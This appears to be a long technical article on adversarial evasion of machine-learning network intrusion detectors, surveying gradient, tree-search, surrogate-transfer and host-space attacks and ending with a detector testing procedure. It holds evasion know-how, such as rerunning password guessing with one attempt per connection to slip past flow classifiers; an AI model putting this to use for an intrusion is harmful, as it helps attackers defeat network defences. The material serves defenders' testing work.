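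With more features, the change to each can be much smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with *n* features and an average weight of size *m*, FGSM shifts the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The two weights in the example average 0.7. If the detector had 100 features with that average weight, changing each by 0.018 would be enough to remove a score of 1.2. Random changes of the same size do far less, because some raise the score and others lower it. Even with two features and an *ε* of 0.9, only one of the four combinations of up and down gets the attack past the boundary.

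Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. A linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99%. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation. It mapped the regions in which a network behaves exactly linearly and found that the FGSM direction crosses more of their borders than a random direction does.

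Intrusion detectors that use more features seem easier to evade. In about 2,200 experiments with neural-network detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of features grew from 30 to 123, though some detectors with only 12 features were easier to evade than those with 30. The attacker in these experiments could alter the features directly, which a real intruder can seldom do.

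One large step can also overshoot. Suppose a detector computes the score (*a* − 1)² − 0.1 and raises an alert when the score is 0 or above, so it treats only values of *a* close to 1 as harmless. An attack at *a* = 1.5 scores 0.15. FGSM with *ε* = 1 moves it to *a* = 0.5, past the harmless range, where the score is again 0.15. Two steps of 0.25 would have moved it to *a* = 1, where the score is −0.1 and the detector raises no alert.

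Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Π<sub>*x*+*S*</sub> (*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *α* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*(*θ*, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*)))

- *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the input after *t* steps.
- *α* is the size of one step.
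- *S* is the set of allowed changes to the original input, for instance all those that alter no feature by more than *ε*.
- Π<sub>*x*+*S*</sub> is the projection. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection moves the input back to the nearest point inside it.

FGSM is a single PGD step of size *ε*. PGD often begins at a random point within the allowed set, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points in case one search gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the searches ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is therefore a common benchmark for attacks on neural networks, but the conjecture remains unproven, and their evidence for it came from images.

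A failed gradient search does not prove that the detector is robust. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary. With the gradient there close to zero, the search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, and many of the attacks that had stalled succeeded.

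### Tree-based detectors

Tree-based models are a more extreme case of the same problem. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, such as whether *a* is above 1.1. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, while a boosted model such as XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) describes tree ensembles as the strongest and most widely used models for flow features.

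A tree's score changes only in jumps. Suppose a tree gives 0.9 when *a* is above 1.1 and 0.2 otherwise. Lowering *a* slightly from 2 still gives 0.9. The gradient is zero everywhere except at 1.1, where it does not exist. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they would leave an input at *a* = 2 unchanged, although lowering *a* to 1.1 would get it past the detector.

Attackers can instead search for the points where a tree ensemble's output jumps. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) formulates this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solution is the input closest to the original that the trees classify differently. On a digit-recognition task, both random forests and boosted trees were extremely easy to evade.

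Zaro's results on network flows are much better for the defender. The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used public collection of labelled flows, and each detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The simulated attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, those a sender controls, such as the size and timing of its own packets. At the largest change that Zaro considered realistic, a typical feature could almost double. The random forest and XGBoost still detected 99.7% of the attacks found by a search designed for trees, which tried values on either side of the models' split points. Zaro also ran an exact search like Kantchelian's, which confirmed the trees' results.

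The difference is probably related to the 40 features that Zaro kept fixed, since an attacker altering an image of a digit can change any pixel. It does not show that trees are safe in general, because an attack might reach the jumps with other features or a larger allowance for change.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attack prepared on a surrogate model has transferred if it also fools the real detector. Surrogates also let attackers use gradient-based methods against tree models, which have no gradients of their own. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on a neural network and used the resulting examples to attack a random forest. It suggests, plausibly, that this can work because models trained on similar data tend to divide up the input space in similar ways.

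In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker's surrogate scores inputs as 0.7*a* + 0.7*b* − 1, a fair approximation to the real detector. Lowering both features by 0.8 gives (1.2, 0.2), which scores −0.02 on the surrogate but 0.08 on the real detector, so it still raises an alert. Lowering both by 0.9 gives −0.16 on the surrogate and −0.06 on the detector, and the attack passes. An attack that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary can fail on the real detector because the two models differ.

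A poor surrogate can lead the attacker to change the input in the wrong direction. If the surrogate scored inputs as 0.2*a* + 1.2*b* − 1, lowering *b* to 0.45 and leaving *a* at 2 would seem to evade detection, but the real detector would score that input 0.87 and still flag it.

An attacker doesn't need much data to train a surrogate if the data resemble the defender's. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 PDF files, and attacks built with them evaded the real classifiers almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of those classifiers. But the simulated attacker had files from the same source as the defender and knew the features and the type of model.

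Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, measured what happens when those assumptions fail. In about 13,000 tests on image classifiers, they varied the source of the training data, the type of model, and the balance between the two classes. A mismatch in any of these weakened the attacks. A mismatch in model type weakened them especially, leaving many almost useless.

They also found that, when the training data were unbalanced, it was easier to disguise an input from the rare class as the common one than the other way round. This is less reassuring for intrusion detection, where malicious traffic is normally the rare class, but it is unknown whether the finding carries over from images to flows.

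Studies differ on which surrogates work best. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that transfer depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Simple surrogates did better in their tests, but Alecci and colleagues found that the simplest was not always the best.

Optimizing an attack further against the surrogate can make it transfer less well. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) prepared attacks on a surrogate neural network and used them against a random forest that detects malware. Single-step FGSM transferred about 19% better on average than PGD, because PGD's repeated steps fitted the change too closely to the surrogate. At an *ε* of 0.01, FGSM fooled the forest 18.9% of the time and PGD 16.0%.

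*Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) lists similarity of model and similarity of data as the main conditions for transfer between intrusion detectors, and notes that attacks are less likely to transfer from a neural network to a decision tree. Measured results vary widely:

- Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, prepared attacks on one neural network and tried them on a range of other detection models. On average 41% of the altered attacks passed as normal traffic.
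- *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested language models that classify network traffic. Attacks succeeded about half the time, whether the surrogate was XGBoost or a simple linear model, so the type of surrogate mattered little.
- In Zaro's experiments, attacks transferred from a neural network had little effect on the random forest or XGBoost.

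These figures are not directly comparable because each experiment sets its own limits on what the attacker may change. Alatawi's measure also counts any altered attack that passes as normal, even if the detector would have missed the original. Together, the figures suggest that keeping a model secret does not reliably protect it, though attacks do not transfer reliably between models either.

### Near the boundary and far from it

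Crafted inputs tend to lie close to the decision boundary because, in the original form of the problem, the attacker wants the smallest change that flips the label and stops searching once it flips. In the example, if change is measured by straight-line distance, the attacker would choose a point just past (1.04, 0.28). Going further would take a larger change and, as far as the attacker can tell from the label, bring no benefit.

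All three successful changes in the table score between −0.04 and −0.06, so the detector would catch them if the operator lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.1. The lower threshold would also produce more false alerts.

An attacker who expects the threshold to change can move the attack further past the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues advised. FGSM with *ε* = 1 moves the attack to (1, 0), where its score is −0.2 and the detector would miss it even with the lower threshold. However, the larger change may interfere with the attack itself.

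A small change to the features can also produce a large change in the score. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on digits, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Such an input is close to the boundary in feature space, but a defender who looked only for scores near the threshold would miss it.

Other attacks get past the detector without any search. Suppose an intruder uses a technique that was missing from the training data and happens to produce the point (0.2, 0.3). The intruder may not even know that the network has a detector. The point scores −0.66, so far on the harmless side that no practical change to the threshold would catch it.

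A classifier learns its decision boundary from training examples, so its score may mean very little in regions that contain none. Biggio and colleagues call such regions "blind spots" when the classifier treats them as legitimate. A gradient search can end up in one by accident. The attacker then cannot be confident of success, because the surrogate model's score there is no more reliable than the detector's.

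Zaro measured how different the two cases are. The plan was to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and to check with a few unfamiliar attacks that the substitute was realistic. The substitute turned out to be unrealistic, and this finding became the subject of the paper. Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time, such as port scans (probes for open services), from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing family. The table gives the results for detectors trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic.

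| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, after the most effective small change | Families missing from training (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.5% | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 98.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 96.2% | 80.3% | 18.2% |

XGBoost was almost as robust to small changes as the random forest but caught only about half as many of the unfamiliar attacks. A fourth detector, based on the transformer design used in language models, caught 22.8% of the unfamiliar attacks, but it was tested only in the version of the experiment that mixed earlier and later traffic. Zaro found the same kind of gap on a second public dataset. Anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close it.

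The averages cover only six families, one with just 104 flows, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to any particular network. Zaro also measured whether flows were detected, not how far they fell from the threshold, and some of the missed flows may have been only just below it. Results were more mixed in earlier work that Zaro cites, where detectors recognised most of the attack types missing from their training but failed on groups whose features differed markedly from anything they had learned.

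## What attackers can change in real network traffic

In most evasion experiments, researchers change the features directly, but an intruder can usually change only the traffic. Changing the traffic also changes the features, though not always as the intruder wants.

### Features, packets and hosts

The infected laptop's connection sends 1,900 bytes in 12 packets, about 158 bytes per packet. Suppose the detector would give it a lower score if the packets were larger. The change could happen in three places:

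- **Feature space.** Someone edits the numbers the classifier reads, for instance by replacing the average of 158 with 190.
- **Problem space.** Someone alters the real object from which software computes the features. Here that means the packets, which the malware could pad with meaningless bytes.
- **Host space.** The intruder runs the attack in a different way on a machine they control. The malware might collect an hour's instructions in one connection instead of six. The packets change as a consequence, without anyone designing them one by one.

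Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formally described the relationship between feature space and problem space. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, added host space because they thought researchers were applying the older term too loosely to networks. In several papers, attacks described as realistic involve editing a recording of traffic that a router has already captured, which an intruder who controls only one laptop cannot access.

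Tests in feature space remain common because they need only a public dataset. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* calls them standard practice. It argues that an attacker could plausibly make the small changes it tests, but does not guarantee that real traffic could produce them. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which moves malicious flows towards the average harmless flow, includes a similar warning. At full strength, its method gives every attack the same values for all adjustable features, whatever the attack's purpose.

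### From features back to packets

Write *z* for the real traffic and *φ* for the software that computes its features, so that *φ*(*z*) = *x*. Computing features from packets is routine. An attacker who has found a helpful change *δ* in feature space has to work backwards, to altered traffic *z*′ for which

*φ*(*z*′) = *x* + *δ*

An attacker who has chosen which features to change must still find packets that produce them. This inverse feature-mapping problem hardly arises with digital images, where the features are the pixels. It is hard with flow records because many different packet sequences produce the same record, and some combinations of features match no packet sequence at all. The gradient shows which features to change but not which packets.

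In the example, the attacker wants to raise the average packet size to 190 bytes without changing any other feature. This isn't possible, because the 12 packets total 1,900 bytes and an average of 190 would require 2,280. The malware can pad its packets to reach 2,280 bytes, which changes the total, or send the original 1,900 bytes in 10 packets, which changes the packet count.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for those that change only because the real object has to remain valid, and write *η* for their combined change. The classifier therefore scores *x* + *δ* + *η*. Suppose the larger average alone would lower the laptop's score from 0.83 to 0.65, below the threshold of 0.70. If the detector treats larger uploads as suspicious, the padding might add 0.08, and the score of 0.73 would raise an alert. Sending fewer packets might instead lower the score slightly further,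 to 0.64. An attacker without the model can't tell whether the side effects will raise or lower the score.

In this notation, the attacker looks for the change *T* to the traffic that gives the lowest score *g*:

minimise *g*(*φ*(*T*(*z*))) = *g*(*x* + *δ* + *η*)

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that *T* has to meet. They developed them mainly for software, but they carry over to traffic:

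- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. Malware can delay or pad its own packets, but it can't shorten someone else's.
- **Preserved semantics.** The attack must still work. Pierazzi and colleagues check this with tests, because no general method can prove that two programs do the same thing.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look normal to a person who examines it.
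- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever happens to the data before it reaches the classifier. Padding achieves nothing if the monitoring software ignores it.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a problem-space attack, which changes the real object, can exist only if a feature-space attack, which changes the features computed from it, exists within the limits the object imposes. If one does, and the attacker knows real changes that can produce every permitted combination of features, success is certain. Someone editing an image roughly meets this second condition, but someone sending network traffic does not.

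A defender could therefore rule out real attacks by showing that no feature-space attack exists, but only if the search covers everything a real attacker could do. Zaro's exact search of the tree-based detectors did not cover all of this, because it limited how much each feature could change.

The inverse problem can be manageable in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Each disguised app took minutes to make. Apps are easier to disguise this way than connections, because an app can contain code that never runs, whereas every extra packet appears in the flow record.

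### Limits that real traffic sets

Features computed from the same packets depend on one another. For example, the bytes per second must equal the total bytes divided by the duration. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) call such rules domain constraints in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. Zaro checked eight of these identities, and every unaltered test flow satisfied all of them. After the simulated attacks, each identity failed on average in 74% to 93% of flows, depending on the attack method and the size of the change.

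Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, found a similar pattern in a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a service. With the largest changes they allowed, PGD got 81% of the previously detected flows past it by altering features of traffic volume. All but one of those 3,895 successes broke at least one rule. When the attacks altered timing features, 2% of FGSM's successes broke a rule, compared with 56% of PGD's. All of the PGD violations came from giving reply times to flows that contained no replies.

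They also altered packets and then recomputed the features. None of the resulting records broke a rule, because real packets produce consistent totals and averages. A consistency check can therefore expose an attacker who edits flow records, but not one who changes the traffic itself.

Constraints also seem to make evasion harder, though how much is uncertain. Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm to learn the constraints from data, then moved each adversarial example to a nearby point that satisfied them. Up to 82% of PGD's examples had broken a constraint, and enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. The 34% figure came from data on phishing websites, not network traffic. An attack that changed one feature at a time broke far fewer constraints, at most 10% after ten steps.

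Zaro's results suggest that requiring linked features to stay arithmetically consistent does little on its own to stop an attack. At the largest change, the convolutional neural network detected 20.7% of the flows when the attack recalculated all the linked features after every step, and 18.7% when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant.

Zaro's attacker could not alter features that describe the packets the victim sends back. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024), also by elShehaby and Matrawy, rates features by how easily an attacker can change them in real traffic. An attacker can change packet lengths and the gaps between packets by adding padding or delays, but the average size of the server's packets is extremely difficult to change.

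How much of the traffic an intruder can change depends on who runs the server. When an intruder guesses passwords on a company's server, the company's software determines the replies, though the intruder can still influence them by changing the requests. When malware on a laptop communicates with the intruder's own server, the intruder can shape the traffic in both directions.

**Protocol validity.** The traffic must also follow the rules of its protocol. For example, TCP packets have flags and UDP packets don't, so a UDP flow with a TCP flag cannot exist. Sheatsley and colleagues' algorithm extracted several such rules from traffic data, including that a rejected connection carries no payload.

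Features alone cannot show whether an altered attack would still work. As a proxy, Sheatsley and colleagues kept each feature within the range already observed for that type of attack. This is reasonable when the original traffic is unavailable, but it excludes any new way of running the attack that falls outside the range. Work on real packets has a similar gap. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, existing problem-space attacks on learned intrusion detectors do not evaluate whether the altered traffic still does harm.

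### Attacks that change packets

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a way around the inverse problem in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. They used a surrogate model to find features likely to pass as harmless, then searched for the altered traffic whose features came closest to these, without requiring an exact match. Their simulated attacker never saw the detector's output. In one version the attacker knew which features the detector used, and in another it had to approximate them.

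In half of the cases Han and colleagues tested, more than 97% of their attacks evaded Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from neural networks. So an attacker may not need an exact solution to the inverse problem. Removing the features that were easiest to manipulate cut the evasion rate by more than half in most cases. Verkerken and colleagues object that Han's group altered recorded traffic. On a live network, packets can get lost or arrive late, so the router may not see the sequence the attacker designed.

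An intruder can also change when packets leave the machine without altering their contents. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies industrial-network detectors that compute features over fixed periods. If the period is one minute, delaying a packet from 59.9 to 60.1 seconds moves it from the first period to the second, which can change the features of both.

One evasion attack required no queries to the detector and no model of normal traffic. It lowered detection of attacks whose flows had enough packets to move between periods, but barely affected detection of other kinds of attack. An evasion attack that could query the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries for each period.

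### Running the attack differently

Verkerken and colleagues define a host-space change as any other set of operations that achieves the same goal using the same machines and no extra privileges. Such a change need not be small in feature space or evade detection.

Verkerken and colleagues checked whether anyone had already tested evasion by running the attack differently on the attacker's own machine. Starting from six influential papers, they collected 316 works, of which 201 tested evasion of learned intrusion detectors. They found none that used this method, though they accept that they may have missed some papers. The nearest case delayed packets by changing the machine's network configuration, which requires administrator rights and also slows harmless traffic to the same target. Only 12 of the 201 works had collected new data from a real network.

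They then tested a tool that guesses passwords for SSH, a service for logging in to computers remotely. One option sets whether the tool makes several login attempts over the same connection or opens a new connection for each attempt. They trained five types of model on harmless traffic and on attack traffic with several attempts per connection. With the tool on that setting, every model detected at least 99.3% of the malicious flows, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. They then switched the tool to one attempt per connection and tested the same models again.

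Two of the test networks simulated the machines in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. The third was a real home network with more than 35 active devices, including laptops, games consoles and smart light bulbs. The table shows the share of malicious flows each model detected after the change.

| Model | 2017 benchmark, trained on this attack only | 2017 benchmark, trained on all its attacks | 2018 benchmark | Real network |
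|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | Under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | Under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% |
| Neural network | 0% | Under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The main exception is gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost. When trained only on password guessing from the 2017 data, it still caught 98.6% of the altered attack, but it caught almost none when trained on every type of attack in that benchmark.

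Verkerken and colleagues also tested the reverse on the real network, training the models on the version with one attempt per connection and testing them on the version with several. The three tree-based models missed every flow, but the support vector machine and the neural network caught them all.

### Why the change had such a large effect

An SSH connection begins with an exchange of messages that sets up encryption, and only then can the client try a password. A typical server allows a password-guessing tool up to six attempts before closing the connection. If the tool opens a new connection for each attempt, it repeats the setup every time and disconnects after one failure.

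The flow records of the two versions therefore look very different. On the real network, connections with several attempts lasted more than four times as long and carried roughly three-quarters fewer bytes per second. Although the attacker did not control the server, the server also sent about two and a half times as many packets because it had more login attempts to answer. Zaro's threat model would have held most of those features of the server's replies fixed.

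When Verkerken and colleagues plotted the flows, the two versions formed separate clusters. A classifier trained on one cluster had learned little about the other, so its output there depended on where its decision boundary happened to lie. This resembles the unfamiliar attacks in Zaro's experiments more than a small, calculated step across the boundary. A single short connection with one failed login also looks much like a person mistyping a password, and a classifier that processes each flow separately can't use the fact that thousands of other flows came from the same machine.

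Verkerken and colleagues also checked whether a researcher could have imitated the change by editing features. They reasoned that six attempts should produce about six times as many packets as one, so they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six, depending on the direction, and updated all dependent features. The edited flows satisfied the domain constraints. They then gave these flows to models trained on the real version of the attack that the edits were meant to imitate.

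If the imitation had been accurate, all five models should have detected it almost perfectly. The support vector machine and the neural network did, but the decision tree, the random forest and gradient boosting detected none of the edited flows. A test based on the edited features would have wrongly suggested that these three models could not detect the attack. The factor of six was a poor guess because the setup messages occur once per connection, however many attempts follow. Edited features can satisfy the constraints, and so be consistent with one another, without matching what the attack would produce.

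### Other ways of running an attack

Verkerken and colleagues also tried two other password-guessing tools against the models trained on the benchmarks. With one tool, the three tree-based models caught at most about 2% of malicious flows, while the support vector machine and the neural network caught 89% or more. With the other, detection was 33% or less for eight of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were the neural network on the 2018 benchmark, with 88%, and the random forest on the 2017 benchmark, with 66%.

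Changes that required more control over the machine were less effective. An attacker with full administrator rights can delay packets or make the connection unreliable. Verkerken and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of delay and of lost, corrupted or duplicated packets. Only the random forest trained on the 2018 data failed completely, and the other models detected between 73% and 99% of the malicious flows. Replacing the machine's operating system, which would normally require physical access, also made that random forest fail, but the others detected 75% or more.

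This is probably because neither change affected the number of login attempts per connection. The connections became slower or slightly irregular, but their overall structure stayed the same. Running more guesses in parallel against one server changed neither the flow records nor the detection rate.

Further tests suggest that the problem is not limited to password guessing:

- **Slow denial of service.** This attack keeps many connections to a web server open until the server can't accept new ones. All five models had detected more than 99.8% of its flows on the 2017 benchmark, but they detected none when the attack ran with different settings.
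- **Web address guessing.** Here a tool tries many addresses in search of hidden pages. The tree-based models detected 20% of the altered attack's flows, and the other two models detected none.
- **Port scanning.** Detection fell from about 99% to between 57% and 71%. Some of the new scans resembled those in the training data, and the models still caught them.

More complex detectors did no better on the original password-guessing test. A recurrent neural network, an anomaly detector and a large language model given labelled examples had each detected about 99% or more of the flows before the change, but detected none after it.

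### Is evasion still impractical?

elShehaby and Matrawy's argument that evasion remains impractical applies mainly to attackers who calculate a precise change in advance, so Verkerken and colleagues' results do not contradict it. An attacker who runs the same attack in a different way has no calculated features to reproduce. The altered traffic is valid because ordinary software produced it, and the attack still works because the tool supports both ways of running it.

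But a host-space change is less predictable than a calculated one. In the password-guessing tests, the intruder used one version of the attack because they expected the detector to know the other. A real intruder would rarely know which versions were in the training data. Still, trying another version takes little effort, and an intruder who chooses one for unrelated reasons may evade the detector by accident.

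It is also unclear how often this would happen against commercial detectors. Most of the models had seen only one version of the attack, while a vendor might train on several. When Verkerken and colleagues added the new version to the training data, detection rose above 99.9%, and detection of the original attack did not fall. Such retraining protects only against versions someone has thought to run, and they warn that training on too many might weaken detection of other attacks.

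The researchers tested only detectors that judge flow records, so other defences may not have the same weakness. They expect detectors that analyse which machines communicate with each other to be unaffected, because the attack still involves the same two machines. Counting new connections from each machine might even make the altered attack easier to notice, since it could need up to six times as many connections to make the same number of guesses. The SSH server can also log every failed login, however the tool divides its attempts between connections.

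## Testing and hardening a detector before deployment

The detectors that Verkerken and colleagues tested caught at least 99.3% of the malicious flows from one version of a password-guessing attack, but often none from another. An acceptance test that included only the first version would have passed all the detectors. The conclusions an operator can draw from a test depend on which attacks it includes, what data it uses and how it counts successes.

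### A test procedure

The first step is to define the threat model, which sets out which attackers the detector has to withstand, what they can alter and whether they will see when connections are blocked. If the attacker controls one laptop, the test may change how that laptop sends its traffic, but not the flow records on the router. The team also agrees on the pass marks at this stage, before anyone has seen a result. If it can investigate 100 false alerts a day on a network with a million daily flows, the detector needs a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.01%, whatever its detection rate.

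**Step 2: Splitting the data by time.** The test traffic should be later than the training traffic. A random split puts nearly identical flows from the same attack session in both sets, so the classifier can recognise in the test what it saw in training. Zaro measured the difference with the same detectors and data. The convolutional neural network detected 99.9% of known attacks after a random split, but 96.2% when it trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and was tested on the latest 30%. The tree-based models lost half a percentage point or less. The data covers only five days, though, so even this split shows little about how a detector's performance changes over months.

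**Step 3: Setting the threshold on harmless flows from the training period.** The operator keeps some harmless flows out of training, scores them, and chooses the threshold that only the intended share of them reaches. Zaro held back 20,000 and aimed for 1%, so 200 flows reach the threshold. On the later traffic, the false-alarm rates were 1.4% to 1.6%. On the invented network with a million flows a day, that would mean 14,000 to 16,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. An operator who set the threshold on the test traffic would not see this rise.

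Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless traffic. At a rate of 0.01%, only two of Zaro's 20,000 flows would be expected to exceed the threshold, and chance could easily make that zero or four. The random error in a count of *k* false alarms is about √*k*, so an estimate good to within 10% takes about 100 false alarms. At 0.01%, that requires a million harmless flows, and more if many come from the same sessions.

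**Step 4: Run a baseline.** Record the detection and false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic and unaltered attacks. If the test will include calculated attacks, add a control that changes the same features by the same amount in random directions, as Zaro did. A detector that fails the control is fragile, and an intruder could evade it without knowing anything about the model.

**Step 5: Rerunning each attack type in several variants on a test network.** The network should be isolated, and the organisation should own every machine on it. The variants should differ in ways that a real attacker could use and still achieve the goal, such as the pace, the amount of data per connection, the number of attempts per connection and the tool. The recorded packets should go through the same software that computes features in production. At least one variant of each attack should be kept out of the training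 data.

Testers also have to confirm that each modified attack still works. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* sorts simulated attacks into four levels of realism. Level 1 edits features freely, and level 2 respects the links between them. Level 3 changes real traffic but may stop the attack from working. For example, adding long delays would ruin a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server. At level 4, the traffic is real and the attack works. A test network makes level 4 possible, and an operator can add level 2 attacks with little effort to search for weaknesses to attacks that nobody thought to run.

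**Step 6: Report the results for each variant.** The next table shows invented results for password guessing, with 30 runs of each variant.

| Variant | Flows | Flows detected | Runs with at least one alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 12,000 | 99.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Slower pace | 12,000 | 97.0% | 30 of 30 |
| One attempt per connection | 72,000 | 0% | 0 of 30 |

The detection rate over all flows is about 25%, and the average of the three rates is about 66%. An operator can't see from either figure that one variant evades the detector completely. The last column matters because one alert may be enough for an analyst to find the attack, even if the detector misses most of its flows. Thirty runs is a small sample, since a detector that missed one run in ten would catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

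Each row should also include the false-alarm rate. That rate will be the same in every row if the threshold and the background traffic stay the same, so a difference means that something other than the attack changed between runs.

### Benchmarks with errors in them

Most organisations have few recorded attacks of their own, so they rely on public collections. Two of the most common are CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both recorded on laboratory networks. Zaro summarises later research on their errors. Engelen and colleagues documented systematic errors in how the 2017 collection grouped packets into flows and labelled them, and released a corrected version. Liu and colleagues measured errors in several collections and released improved data. Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance.

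Even a corrected dataset needs cleaning. Zaro took about 2.1 million flows from the improved 2017 data and removed 384,774 (18%). Some were exact copies of other flows. Others had the same features as a flow with a different label, so no classifier could get both right. If copies of a flow end up in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by memorizing them.

Laboratory traffic can also contain clues that have nothing to do with attacks. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, from September 2026, describes one in UNSW-NB15, an Australian collection. Every packet carries a time-to-live counter, which starts at a value typical of the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the harmless and the malicious traffic, so the counter partly reveals which machine sent a flow. The test trained XGBoost on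 this collection and tried it on the 2018 one, which comes from another network:

- With only the time-to-live features removed, it detected 3.4% of the attacks on the other network.
- With packet-length features removed as well, it detected 1.5%.
- With three more features removed, nine in all, it detected 87.1%.

The detector's score on the original network stayed at about 0.997 out of 1 in all three cases, so testing on that network alone could not have revealed the problem. The 87.1% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the final set of features using results from the second network.

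### Edits that no traffic could produce

An attack that edits features directly may succeed only by creating impossible flow records. Recounting the results of Espindola and colleagues with only the evasions that passed their eight consistency checks changes some of them a great deal:

| Method and features altered | Detected flows that evaded | Evasions that also passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
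| FGSM, timing | 61% | 60% |
| PGD, timing | 60% | 26% |
| PGD, traffic volume | 81% | 0.02% (one flow) |

If a test reported only the middle column, PGD on traffic volume would appear to be the greatest danger, although almost none of the flows it produces could exist. Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, since a record can pass all eight and still be impossible for some other reason.

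In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the classifier's errors may come from the attacks distorting the traffic classes rather than from a real weakness in the model. For example, if an edit reduces a flood of requests to a few, the classifier may be right to label the traffic harmless. They urge extreme caution about defences developed using such tests.

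The choice of test conditions can reverse a recommendation. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* found that a random forest with 99.98% accuracy on unaltered traffic lost 73 percentage points at the smallest change it tried. A convolutional neural network kept 95.5% accuracy, and the paper recommends that kind of model. In Zaro's tests, the random forest was the more robust of the two. The two studies used different traffic, but Zaro also held fixed the features that a sender cannot control, which probably explains part of the disagreement. High accuracy on unaltered traffic would not have helped an operator predict which result to expect.

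### What counts as a successful attack

Papers usually summarise an evasion test with an attack success rate, but they calculate it in different ways. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 malicious flows and 1,000 harmless ones. The detector caught 900 of the malicious flows before the change and catches 720 afterwards, and it still misses the 100 it missed at first. It classifies all the harmless flows correctly both before and after.

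| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result | Definition used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered attacks that pass, out of all altered attacks | 280 / 1,000 | 28% | Alatawi |
| Attacks that pass only because of the change, out of all altered attacks | 180 / 1,000 | 18% | *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* |
| Detected attacks that pass after the change, out of those detected before | 180 / 900 | 20% | Espindola and colleagues |
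| Correct answers that become wrong, out of all altered flows | 180 / 2,000 | 9% | *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* |

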